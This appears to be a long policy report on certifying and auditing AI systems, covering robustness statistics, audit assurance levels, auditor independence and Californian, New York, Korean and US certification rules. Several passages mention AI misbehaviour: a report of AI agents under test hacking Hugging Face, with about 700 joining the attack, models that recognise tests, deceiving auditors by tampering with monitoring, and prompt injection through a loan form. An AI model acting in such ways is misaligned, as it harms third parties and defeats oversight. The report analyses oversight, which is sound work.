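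#### From one picture to the whole category

RoMA measures a network's robustness near a single input. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends this to whole categories by running RoMA on a sample of inputs from each category and averaging the results. In a test on another network with 100 images per category, scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

These scores make the network look more reliable than it is, because gRoMA skips every image that the network gets wrong before any disturbance is added, and this network was only 93.7% accurate on its test set. The score therefore measures whether correct answers stay correct when the image is disturbed. A loan-scoring system that consistently refused the same good applicants, however they worded their applications, could score very well on this measure.

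The margin of error is also wide. Levy and colleagues set it at five percentage points, so a score of 99.52% supports only the claim that the true figure is above about 94.5%. They put the risk of exceeding this margin at less than 0.16% in every category, using Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that bounds the chance that a sample average is off by more than a given amount. The formula requires limits that no individual value can cross, and they estimated these from the spread of the values. The only certain limits are 0 and 1, and with those the formula allows a chance of up to 61% that the true figure is more than five points below the score.

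#### Does it reach the aviation standard?

The best support for RoMA comes from comparisons with exact answers. Levy and Perl report that its estimates were within 1% of the true values on 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, which are small enough for an exact calculation. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of language models with random typing errors, its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, even though the values often did not follow a bell curve.

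An error of 0.17 percentage points is small next to a limit of 1%, but it is 1.7 million times larger than one in a billion. The bell curve is the weak point because the estimate depends on its shape far from the average, where the assessor has no data to check it. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations above the average, while a sample of 1,000 will rarely contain anything beyond four.

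Hoeffding's inequality requires even more samples. Levy and Perl recommend using it to calculate in advance how many samples a one-in-a-billion limit requires at 99% confidence. If each result is scored between 0 and 1, the answer is about 2.3 billion billion, which would take a computer testing a million images a second some 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and that systems that are safe enough could fail certification as a result.

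Their main example is an automatic emergency brake. They divide its failures by cause, such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise, and multiply the probability of failure under each condition by how often that condition occurs. The sum must stay within the overall limit. This is a sensible way to divide up a risk, but the example contains no measurements. It also compares a probability per image with a limit per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be about 100,000 times stricter than the limit per hour.

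Levy and Perl mention loan decisions in the first sentence of their summary, but their certificate does not cover fairness, explainability, deliberate attacks or inputs from outside the operating domain. It would not cover a case where an applicant types an instruction to the model into a free-text field.

For a loan score, the first stage of the proposal is more useful than the second. A financial regulator could, for instance, require that harmless differences in wording change the outcome of no more than one application in 1,000, and could list the kinds of wording, scans and languages that the service must handle. It could also weight the failure rates as in the braking example. If 90% of applications arrive as typed text with a failure rate of 0.05%, and 10% arrive as scans with a rate of 0.4%, the overall rate is 0.085%, just under the 0.1% limit.

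The assessor can check such a limit by counting failures instead of using RoMA. Counting works even if a laboratory's model doesn't provide a confidence score for each answer, or if the text fails the bell-curve check, as it often does. It also takes fewer tests. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, 299 applications are enough if none fails, while Hoeffding's inequality with limits of 0 and 1 would require about 15,000.

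### Four levels of assurance

Besides running more test cases, an assessor can deepen an assessment by asking for more access, spending more time and relying less on the company's own claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades these choices in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), intended for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | What it can still miss |
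|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several versions of the system through a connection, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems; test logs, incident records and safety documents; staff from several departments | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
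| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and decision records; authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

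The levels measure how confident the auditor is in its findings, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with near certainty that a company's safeguards are poor. The paper's example conclusions are stronger at higher levels. At AAL-1, the auditor found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, the auditor has repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

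Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as rough and very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research. Even with heavy investment, they expected AAL-3 no sooner than early 2027 and AAL-4 no sooner than late 2027.

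#### What would carry over to a loan score

Even the cheapest level would take up a large part of the hypothetical firm's €1 million yearly revenue. Much of that money would pay for checks on risks the firm doesn't pose. Its score can't help anybody build a weapon, and the firm has no secret training runs because it trains no models.

Some of the methods would still be useful. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. A dishonest loan-scoring firm could send the assessor's applications to an expensive model and the bank's to a cheap one, so 299 perfect results would not show how well the bank's service works. The assessor can guard against this by sending some test cases through the bank's own connection. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and an audit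 to lose its validity when those assumptions no longer hold. For a loan score, these assumptions would cover the version of the laboratory's model, the firm's instructions and the type of applicant.

Access is a bigger obstacle than cost. An assessor who suspects that a laboratory's model can recognise tests can't examine its internals without the laboratory's permission. If the laboratory allowed an audit, the results could serve every firm that builds on the model. Even without that access, a loan-scoring certificate could state how thoroughly the service was checked, for example that the assessor tested it from outside and verified the live version but did not examine the underlying model.

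Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher level where a mistaken audit would do more damage or the company has strong incentives to cut corners, but they don't give a formula for choosing one.

### When to stop

An authority or assessor should add a check as long as the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the burden it imposes. The expected harm prevented is the probability that the service has a fault, multiplied by the probability that the check finds it and by the harm the fault would otherwise cause. The burden consists of the assessor's fee, the company's losses while it waits, the benefits customers miss in the meantime, and the risk of rejecting a good service by mistake.

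Suppose the firm's service scores 100,000 applications a year. A failure turns an approval into a refusal and costs the applicant €1,000. Each test costs €10, and the assessor has already run 299 without a failure.

| Next step | Extra tests | Cost of the tests | Harm prevented in a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit from 1% to 0.1% | 2,696 | €26,960 | €900,000 |
| Lower it again to 0.01% | 26,961 | €269,610 | €90,000 |

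The first step's benefit reaches €900,000 only if the service fails 1% of the time and the tests lead the firm to fix it. If there is a 10% chance of both, the expected benefit is €90,000. The tests cost about €27,000, and if they delay the launch by half a month while existing banks keep paying, the firm loses another €33,000. The total of about €60,000 is still less than the expected benefit, so the first step is worth taking. The second step is not worth taking, because even without a delay it costs about three times the losses it could prevent in a year.

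If a large lender used the same score for 10 million applications a year, the second step could prevent up to €9 million of harm for the same €270,000. The right depth of testing therefore depends mainly on how many people a service affects and how badly a failure hurts them. The supplier's size matters much less, although a delay that a large company would hardly notice could put a small company out of business. A staged launch, starting with few applicants, can reduce both the delay and the early harm.

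The same comparison applies to different kinds of checks. After 3,000 applications from one bank, another 27,000 from the same bank can't reveal a fault that only appears among a different bank's customers. Spending €50,000 on records from new districts may prevent more harm than spending €250,000 on more applications from the first bank. It makes sense to start with the checks that prevent the most harm per euro, which will often include reading the file. It also makes sense to run slow checks at the same time, so that the firm waits only once.

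Every figure in such a calculation is an estimate, and the probability of an undiscovered fault is the hardest to estimate. A regulator that kept the results of past assessments could replace some of the guesses with data, for instance by recording how often testing on fresh loan records revealed a problem that the firm's own tests had missed. Until such data exist, the assessor can try several plausible values. In the example, the first step is worth doing as long as the chance of a serious fault is above about 7%.

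The rule also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The applicants bear the harm and the firm's investors bear most of the cost of delay, so a legislature may reasonably give more weight to a euro lost by a wrongly refused applicant. It may also refuse to trade some harms, such as discrimination by ethnic origin, for money at all. For a power grid or a nuclear plant, one failure could outweigh all the savings from quicker approval. The authority would therefore do better to set a maximum failure probability first, as Levy and Perl propose, and use the cost comparison only for any further checks. If no affordable amount of testing can show that the system stays within that limit, the operator can still restrict what the AI may do. For example, the AI could recommend a change to the grid while a simpler, proven system blocks any dangerous command.

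## Who should do the checking, and who should pay?

The hypothetical loan-scoring firm knows its service better than any outsider and could test it fastest, but it also has the most to gain from passing. A legislature that doesn't want to rely on the firm's own tests can require it to hire a private certifier. It can instead have a public body assign the certifier and pay it from a fund that all providers contribute to, or it can set up a state laboratory.

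| Who checks | Knowledge | Independence | Capacity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Best on its own service, but likely to repeat its own oversights | None | Grows with the number of providers | Fastest |
| A private certifier that the provider chooses and pays | Compares many services, but sees only what the contract allows | Weak if the provider can hire somebody else next year | Grows with demand, as far as there are specialists | Weeks to months |
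| A private certifier that a common fund assigns and pays | The same, and the fund can collect the results from all providers | Stronger, because the provider can't reward a lenient report | The same specialists | Slightly slower, because of the assignment |
| A state laboratory | Can combine confidential data from many lenders, but may struggle to match private salaries | Independent of the provider, but not of the government | Limited by its budget | Slow if a queue forms |

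The queue for a state laboratory could be long. Suppose the laboratory has 20 assessors who work in pairs, and each pair needs three months to assess a service. It can complete 40 assessments a year, so if 100 services apply at once, the last one waits two and a half years for its result. A state laboratory therefore suits a field with few providers, such as control systems for nuclear plants, better than a field with many, such as loan scoring.

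A common fund also needs a rule for dividing the bill. If 100 firms need an assessment at €60,000 each, the fund needs €6 million. Equal shares would cost every firm the same €60,000 it would have paid a certifier directly. If the firms have a combined revenue of €1.2 billion and each contributes in proportion to its own revenue, each pays 0.5% of that revenue. The invented firm would owe €5,000, and a company with €100 million in revenue would owe €500,000. The larger company might object that it is subsidizing its competitors, though its score probably affects far more applicants.

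### When the client pays the certifier

Legal scholars call auditors and certifiers "gatekeepers" because a company may need their approval to reach investors or customers. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) summarises the traditional argument for trusting them even though their clients pay them: an auditor with many clients would be foolish to risk its reputation with all of them to please one. But this argument holds only if the market finds out when an auditor has failed, and if the auditor doesn't depend too heavily on any single client's fees.

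Langenbucher doubts that reputation protects buyers of AI audits. A start-up auditor has no reputation to lose, so attracting clients with lenient reports may be rational. Large accounting firms have a reputation to lose, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they audit. In loan scoring, market participants are also unlikely to notice failures that involve wrongly refused loans.

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

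- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- A second team measured some of the same chimneys and outlets again, without warning the auditor which ones.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, apparently because a bad reading now had a good chance of reaching the regulator.

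This is strong evidence that the payment system matters, because the plants were split into groups at random. But the researchers made the changes together, so the trial can't show how much assignment and central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Repeating a measurement is also easier for a chimney than for a loan score. A second assessor could quickly repeat the test with reworded applications, but would need repayment data to check for wrongful refusals.

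The repeat checks don't have to be frequent if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an assessor saves €20,000 by skipping the test on fresh loan records, and a second team repeats one assessment in ten. Skipping the test then becomes unprofitable once the penalty exceeds €200,000. If each assessment brings €10,000 in profit, losing more than 20 future assignments would be a large enough penalty. The state could do the repeat checks itself, which would take far fewer staff than assessing every service. For checks that buyers rarely demand, such as those on wrongful refusals, this combination of assigned private assessors and public rechecks looks better than any of the four designs alone.

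### The PIP breast implants

An outside certifier can also fail by checking too little. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. EU law required a notified body to assess such implants, and PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company separate from TÜV AUSTRIA. Estimates of how many women received PIP implants worldwide range from about 300,000 to 400,000.

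According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. A German patient sued, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The French medicines regulator discovered it during an inspection in 2010.

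The Court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records, although it had to act if there were signs that a device did not comply. The Court left compensation to national law. As Langenbucher recounts, Germany's highest civil court then found that TÜV Rheinland had met its obligations and could rely on PIP's documents. French courts found the same company negligent for the same conduct, which opened the way to compensation for thousands of women.

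A common fund might not have helped in the PIP case, because an assigned assessor that only had to read the documents could also have missed the fraud. EU rules now require unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers. The equivalent for loan scoring would be unannounced test applications sent through a bank's own connection.

### California's two laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. Neither law requires AI companies to hire them. SB 813 lets auditors seek a state designation as an "independent verification organization" (IVO), and AB 1405 requires registration for certain audits.

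| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Auditors who want to be an IVO | Anyone who audits, for somebody else, the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law |
| Date | Rules due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Entry | The agency judges expertise, methods and independence | The auditor pays a fee and submits information |
| Sanction | Suspension or loss of the designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

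#### How an auditor becomes an IVO

The law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), assigns the job to California's Government Operations Agency. By the 2028 deadline, the agency must publish its criteria and application requirements and develop procedures for ending a designation. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

An applicant has to describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it wants to use. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Starting a year after designation, an IVO has to report annually on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. It can lose the designation for reasons that include misleading statements, poor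 records, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state must certify these organisations by January 2028. But the law sets that deadline for the rules and gives no date for the first designation, so companies may have to wait longer for an IVO.

#### What the registry does

The registry law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires an auditor to list its certifications and the state laws under which it does audits, and to provide a written procedure that names the standards it applies. The agency publishes this information with a registration number. It doesn't check the auditor's competence first, and it must state that registration is not an endorsement, so a bank should not treat the number as a sign of quality.

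The law's rules for audit reports are more useful. Auditors must tell the company what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access, and they must keep the supporting documents for ten years. If the hypothetical firm's auditor couldn't examine the laboratory's model, the auditor would have to state that in the report. But the report goes to the firm, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or show it to the bank.

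*AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025) gives the agency's estimate that running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier draft of the bill. If 100 auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which could drive out small specialists. The law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover all of it.

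#### Conflicts of interest

Both laws let the company under assessment pay. SB 813 allows market rates but forbids an IVO to accept a fee that depends on the result. AB 1405 likewise allows "reasonable compensation", and it adds these rules:

- An auditor may not audit a system or control that it helped to design, build or run.
- It may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
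- It may not assign somebody who was responsible for the audited matter at the company within the past 12 months.
- An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law dropped this. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

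These rules cover open conflicts of interest, but not an auditor's hope of being rehired by the same client next year. A plant in Gujarat could influence its auditor without a contract tying the fee to the result, because it could choose another auditor. California has neither random assignment nor repeat checks to counter this. The EU is stricter on consulting and bars notified bodies from any consulting work that might compromise their judgment or integrity.

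#### For and against

*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents SB 813 as a flexible, voluntary framework that California needs because Washington has not acted. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported both bills as complementary. An advocacy sheet, *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, makes the fullest case for the model. It argues that expert bodies can update their methods faster than legislators can update a law, and that companies will compete for a "gold standard" seal. A state could make the seal more attractive by protecting verified companies from lawsuits.

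California didn't grant that protection. Under SB 813, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This seems right, because a company could otherwise use a lenient audit to escape paying its victims. But it makes the seal less valuable, and the hope that companies will compete for it depends on buyers being able to tell a strict verifier from a lax one. The experience with TRUSTe's privacy seals is a reason to doubt that they can. California could avoid that problem if the agency withdraws designations from lax verifiers, as the advocates expect.

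The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California would add to regulatory fragmentation by creating its own system of AI auditing and standards while national and international standards are still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere, but only "to the extent practicable". If other states copy the registry, an auditor may also have to register and pay in each of them. The association's members would be among the companies facing audits, but OpenAI, which could face them too, supported both bills.

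### New York City's bias audits

California's registry relies on complaints, an approach that has worked badly in New York City. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

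Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit results and notices to applicants. They found audit results from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that ignores the law. This is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

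The New York State Comptroller audited the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the department.

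The city required independent auditors, but few employers seem to have used them, and hardly anybody checked. Under AB 1405, too, the state agency may investigate after it receives a report of misconduct. The company that hired a lenient auditor won't complain, and the applicants probably won't know that an audit took place. The law protects an auditor's employees who report violations, and they may be the most useful source of reports. Random checks on finished audits would be better, since they don't depend on anybody coming forward.

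Langenbucher adds that New York does not require bias auditors to hold a licence or other credential, and that the prescribed comparison detects only some forms of discrimination. More enforcement would not enable it to detect the others.

### Auditors for the largest AI companies

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadline is one of four under the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the accord is not binding.

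That gives each company 28 days to find an auditor. The order of the steps is also odd, because the companies are to hire auditors before they have settled what the auditors should check against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. Illinois, by contrast, passed a law in July that compels major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

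A recent inquiry at OpenAI illustrates how hard independence is to achieve even when the investigators take no fee. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

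- METR took no payment, but the researchers used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, mainly because there was far too much material for three people to read.
- OpenAI decided which dates the inquiry covered. Its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the inquiry. The researchers could state whether it had removed anything important, and wrote that it had not, except where the report said so.

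Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned their dependence on the credits could weaken the investigation. Stan adds that the model they used was from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If such a model overlooked or misreported something in the records, three people might not have noticed.

The hope of future access may be a bigger problem than the credits. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is unflattering, since it found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. Still, a non-profit that needs to be invited to the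 next inquiry has some of the same incentives as an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year.

A common fund could have paid for the credits, but only a law or a contract could have given the researchers a right to enter OpenAI or to publish without its consent. SB 813 requires an IVO to reach its conclusions free from the assessed company's control. The agency will have to decide whether terms like OpenAI's would meet this requirement. Free test access seems acceptable, and it may be the only way a small assessor can afford to do the work. A company's power to choose the period under review and edit the report is harder to justify.

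### Should a certifier pay for its mistakes?

If a certifier had to compensate the people its errors harmed, it would have a reason to be careful no matter who paid its fee. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if it had worked carefully. Supporters of this rule for financial auditors argue that victims, unlike the client, have no reason to avoid suing the auditor, and that courts would not need to decide how much care is enough.

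Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI certifiers, partly because terms such as "fairness" have no settled meaning, so a certifier may learn only in court which definition it should have used. This makes lawsuits hard to predict and insurance expensive, and encourages certifiers to demand more precautions than are worthwhile. A certifier also usually sees only part of a system, so the provider can often prevent the harm more cheaply. Even after the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors.

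Another objection is that strict liability would raise the price of a certificate. In the earlier example with made-up figures, 2 of 83 certified services were unsafe. If each of them caused €2 million of harm and all the victims claimed, the certifier would owe €4 million, or about €48,000 per certificate. It can't tell which two services are unsafe, so it would have to charge all 83 firms. The 81 safe firms would then each pay €108,000 instead of €60,000, and some might leave the market. If only one victim in ten sued, the extra charge would fall to about €4,800, but the certifier would also have less incentive to be careful. Strict liability might do little for loan scoring, because people refused a loan rarely sue.

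Langenbucher proposes two layers of transparency instead. Certifiers would publish their testing standards and methods so that policymakers and competitors could compare and improve them. They would issue only a certificate or score for each company they assess, with an explanation of what they tested but not of how the company met the requirements. Langenbucher accepts that this reduces a certifier's competitive advantage and could lock in methods too early, but considers opaque certificates worse.

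A provider may also adjust its service to the published tests. Certifiers can limit this by publishing the type of test and the pass mark while keeping the individual test cases secret.

Under the proposal, certifiers would also need accreditation and independence rules like those for notified bodies. Their clients would need a person or group who can connect the technical and legal sides, such as a board committee on AI. That requirement suits a bank better than a firm with 12 employees, where the person who talks to the assessor probably also wrote the software.

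Certifiers should sometimes pay damages even if they are not strictly liable. The argument about unsettled terms is convincing when a certifier chose one reasonable measure of fairness over another, but much weaker when it claimed to have tested the live service and had only read the documents. A negligence rule can distinguish these cases, and it would be easier to apply if certifiers published their methods, because a court could then compare what a certifier promised with what it did.

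EU law leaves this largely open. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher thinks this insurance probably covers claims by the provider, not by the public. The revised EU product liability rules treat AI providers as manufacturers but don't extend to certifiers. An applicant seeking compensation from a careless certifier would therefore have to rely on national law, and the PIP rulings suggest the outcome could depend on the country.

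## Can a cloud security certificate count towards an AI certificate?

A cloud security certificate can replace part of the security check in an AI assessment, but none of the checks on whether the AI is accurate or treats people fairly. The hypothetical loan-scoring service runs on a public cloud whose operator holds such certificates. Its assessor could rely on them instead of visiting the data centre, but would still have to test the scores for accuracy and fairness. How much work this saves depends on what the cloud's assessors examined, and South Korea and the United States are both changing what those assessors examine.

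### Korea's cloud certificate

Cloud companies that want to sell to Korean public bodies need a certificate from the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), which began in 2016. Public bodies must also give certified services priority when they buy, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The invented firm would need a certificate to sell its score to a government agency, but private banks follow separate rules. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) explains that, since April, financial companies that meet security conditions can use cloud software for administrative and back-office work on their internal networks without special approval. It isn't clear whether a loan score counts as back-office work.

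CSAP covers infrastructure, software and virtual desktop services, according to *클라우드컴퓨팅서비스 보안인증제도(CSAP)*, a guide by the law firm Hwawoo. Infrastructure services, which rent out servers, storage and networks, have to meet 116 controls in 14 areas. A control is a single safeguard, such as a rule about who may enter the server room. Software services can apply for a standard or a simplified certificate, and the guide gives 31 controls in 11 areas for them.

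Since January 2023, there have also been three grades, based on how sensitive the public body's system is. The low grade requires 64 controls, or 30 for software. When Hwawoo wrote its guide in 2024, the middle and high grades had definitions but no control lists of their own.

The controls fall into these groups:

- managerial: security policy, staff responsibilities, continuity of service, compliance with the law
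- physical: protected zones, entry checks, care of equipment and cables
- technical: security of virtual machines, access control
- extra safeguards for services that state bodies use

None of these deals with whether the software gives correct answers. CSAP already lets a company reuse a certificate for its information security management system (ISMS), a separate Korean scheme, in place of certain items. A CSAP certificate lasts five years, with a follow-up assessment in each of the first four.

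#### How many passed, and how long it took

Hwawoo counts 143 certificates issued from 2016 to 2024, of which 114 were still in force in 2024. Software services received another 54 in 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Didim365 Achieves Top Rank in CSAP Consulting*, which uses data from the Korea Internet & Security Agency, the certification body. The consultancy Didim365 advised on 23 of those 54. These figures cover only issued certificates, so they don't show how many companies failed, gave up or never applied.

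The monitoring software company WhaTap Labs writes on its blog that getting the simplified certificate took about half a year. The invented firm could keep selling to private banks during such a wait, but some companies have found the delay frustrating. In 2024, Asia Business Daily quoted Jeon Kyunghun, head of the software company Synapsoft, calling the certificate necessary but complaining of a severe backlog.

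#### Foreign clouds and small software companies

Foreign suppliers objected mainly to Korea's rules on network separation and data location. In 2023, the software association BSA asked the government to require physically separate networks and local data storage only for the high grade, and to limit that grade to fields such as defence. In *‘클라우드컴퓨팅서비스 보안인증에 관한 고시’ 일부개정안* (2024), BSA asked for more public systems to count as low grade. MLex's *South Korea urged to ease cloud security rules* (2025) reports a similar request from the European Chamber of Commerce in Korea.

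Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all obtained the low grade by 2025. The companies with the middle grade, which opens up more of the public market, are domestic ones such as Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and KT Cloud (한, 2026, *문 열린 외산 클라우드, 발 묶인 공공시장…보안 개편 영향은*).

Small Korean companies don't necessarily benefit from keeping foreign clouds out. Choi reports in *Korean Cloud Companies Discuss Public Market Opening... Diverse Intentions Revealed* that when the government was preparing the grades, Naver and KT feared losing the public market, but smaller software companies privately hoped for new business. Software companies rent their infrastructure, so a rule that protects Korean clouds also limits where these companies can build their products.

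### The April 2026 reform

Providers needed more than a CSAP certificate to sell to the Korean state. The Ministry of Science and ICT was responsible for the certificate, and the National Intelligence Service (NIS) did a separate security review. On 20 April 2026, the two bodies announced that they would merge these procedures.

| | Before | From the second half of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The ministry's scheme, then the NIS | The NIS alone |
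| What they check | Technical security, organisation and staff | Mainly technical security |
| Who does the evaluation | Approved CSAP evaluators | The same evaluators |
| Certificates issued under CSAP | Valid for five years | Valid until they expire |
| What CSAP is for | Entry to the public market | Voluntary certification in the private market |

The single NIS system for public cloud security certification will start in July 2027, according to *공공 클라우드 보안인증, 국정원 단일체제 일원화* (박, 2026). The NIS will take over only the essential CSAP items and plans to publish its operating rules and a manual in the first half of 2027. CSAP will become a module of the ISMS certificate. Asia Economy's *Government Unifies Public Cloud Verification Process* reports that a committee of officials, academics and other experts will review whether the results are fair and valid. An NIS official promised shorter certification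 periods, but the article gives no target for time or cost.

Keeping old certificates valid protects companies that have already paid for them. Digital Today quotes the ministry's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myeong, as saying that existing investments should not go to waste. The old certificates will also let some services avoid the new check for a long time. For example, a company that gets a CSAP certificate in June 2027 can use it until June 2032.

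한 (2026) reports in *공공 클라우드 보안체계 전환까지 1년…SaaS 기업 대응 '골든타임'* that Seo Jung-hoon, a manager at Didim365, advises companies to get certified under the old rules first. Didim365 stands to gain from this advice because it sells help with CSAP applications, but the advice makes sense for a company with a public customer waiting. Public bodies signed 656 contracts for digital services in the first half of 2026, about 2.6 times as many as a year earlier.

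#### Where the data and the controls may be

The reform also follows the National Network Security Framework (N2SF), a new way of sorting government data into three tiers. According to *Doing Business In... 2026* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), classified data needs strict physical isolation, sensitive administrative data can go to a private cloud under verified controls, and open data can go to any cloud. The high, middle and low CSAP grades will correspond to these tiers.

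The NIS began consulting on the detailed cloud guidelines later than planned and was still collecting comments in early September, although the government had wanted to revise them by the end of June. 최 (2026) reports in *국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입 문턱 낮춘다* that the draft keeps public data on separate servers in Korea but lets a company run its control systems from abroad. These systems create servers, manage accounts and configure networks. Software barriers such as encryption and access rules would be enough to separate them from other customers' systems. The NIS would also accept security equipment with an international certificate. 방 (2026) reports in *국정원, 보안 제품 국가·공공기관 납품 문호 확대* that this would start in the second half of 2027.

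Korean cloud companies consider the draft unfair because they built separate systems in Korea to satisfy the old rules, while foreign competitors could use the ones they already have. They also doubt that Korean officials could investigate an outage caused by a control system abroad, according to a September article by 한. The second objection is reasonable, but it concerns the system's location, not the owner's nationality.

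The companies in *국가 클라우드 보안 개편에 업계 '촉각'* (한, 2026) propose that the NIS accept their earlier results and check only new or different items. They also want specific requirements for AI services and for the graphics processors that run them. Without these, each public body and evaluator might interpret the rules differently. The market could also shrink in the short term, since some public bodies may postpone moving to the cloud until they know the final criteria.

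The merger removes a repeated security check but adds no check of an AI system's quality. The NIS evaluates AI safety separately. *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* (방, 2026) reports that the agency plans to extend these evaluations from language models to AI agents. A lighter cloud check may leave an AI assessor with less evidence to reuse. CSAP covers how a company organises its security and vets its staff, but under the new procedure the assessor would have to look for this evidence elsewhere, for example in an ISMS certificate.

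### FedRAMP in the United States

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services for US federal agencies. Under a law passed in 2022, an agency should presume that a service's existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate, unless the agency can show a need for more. A supplier can therefore use the same evidence for many agencies, but each agency still decides whether to allow the service on its own systems.

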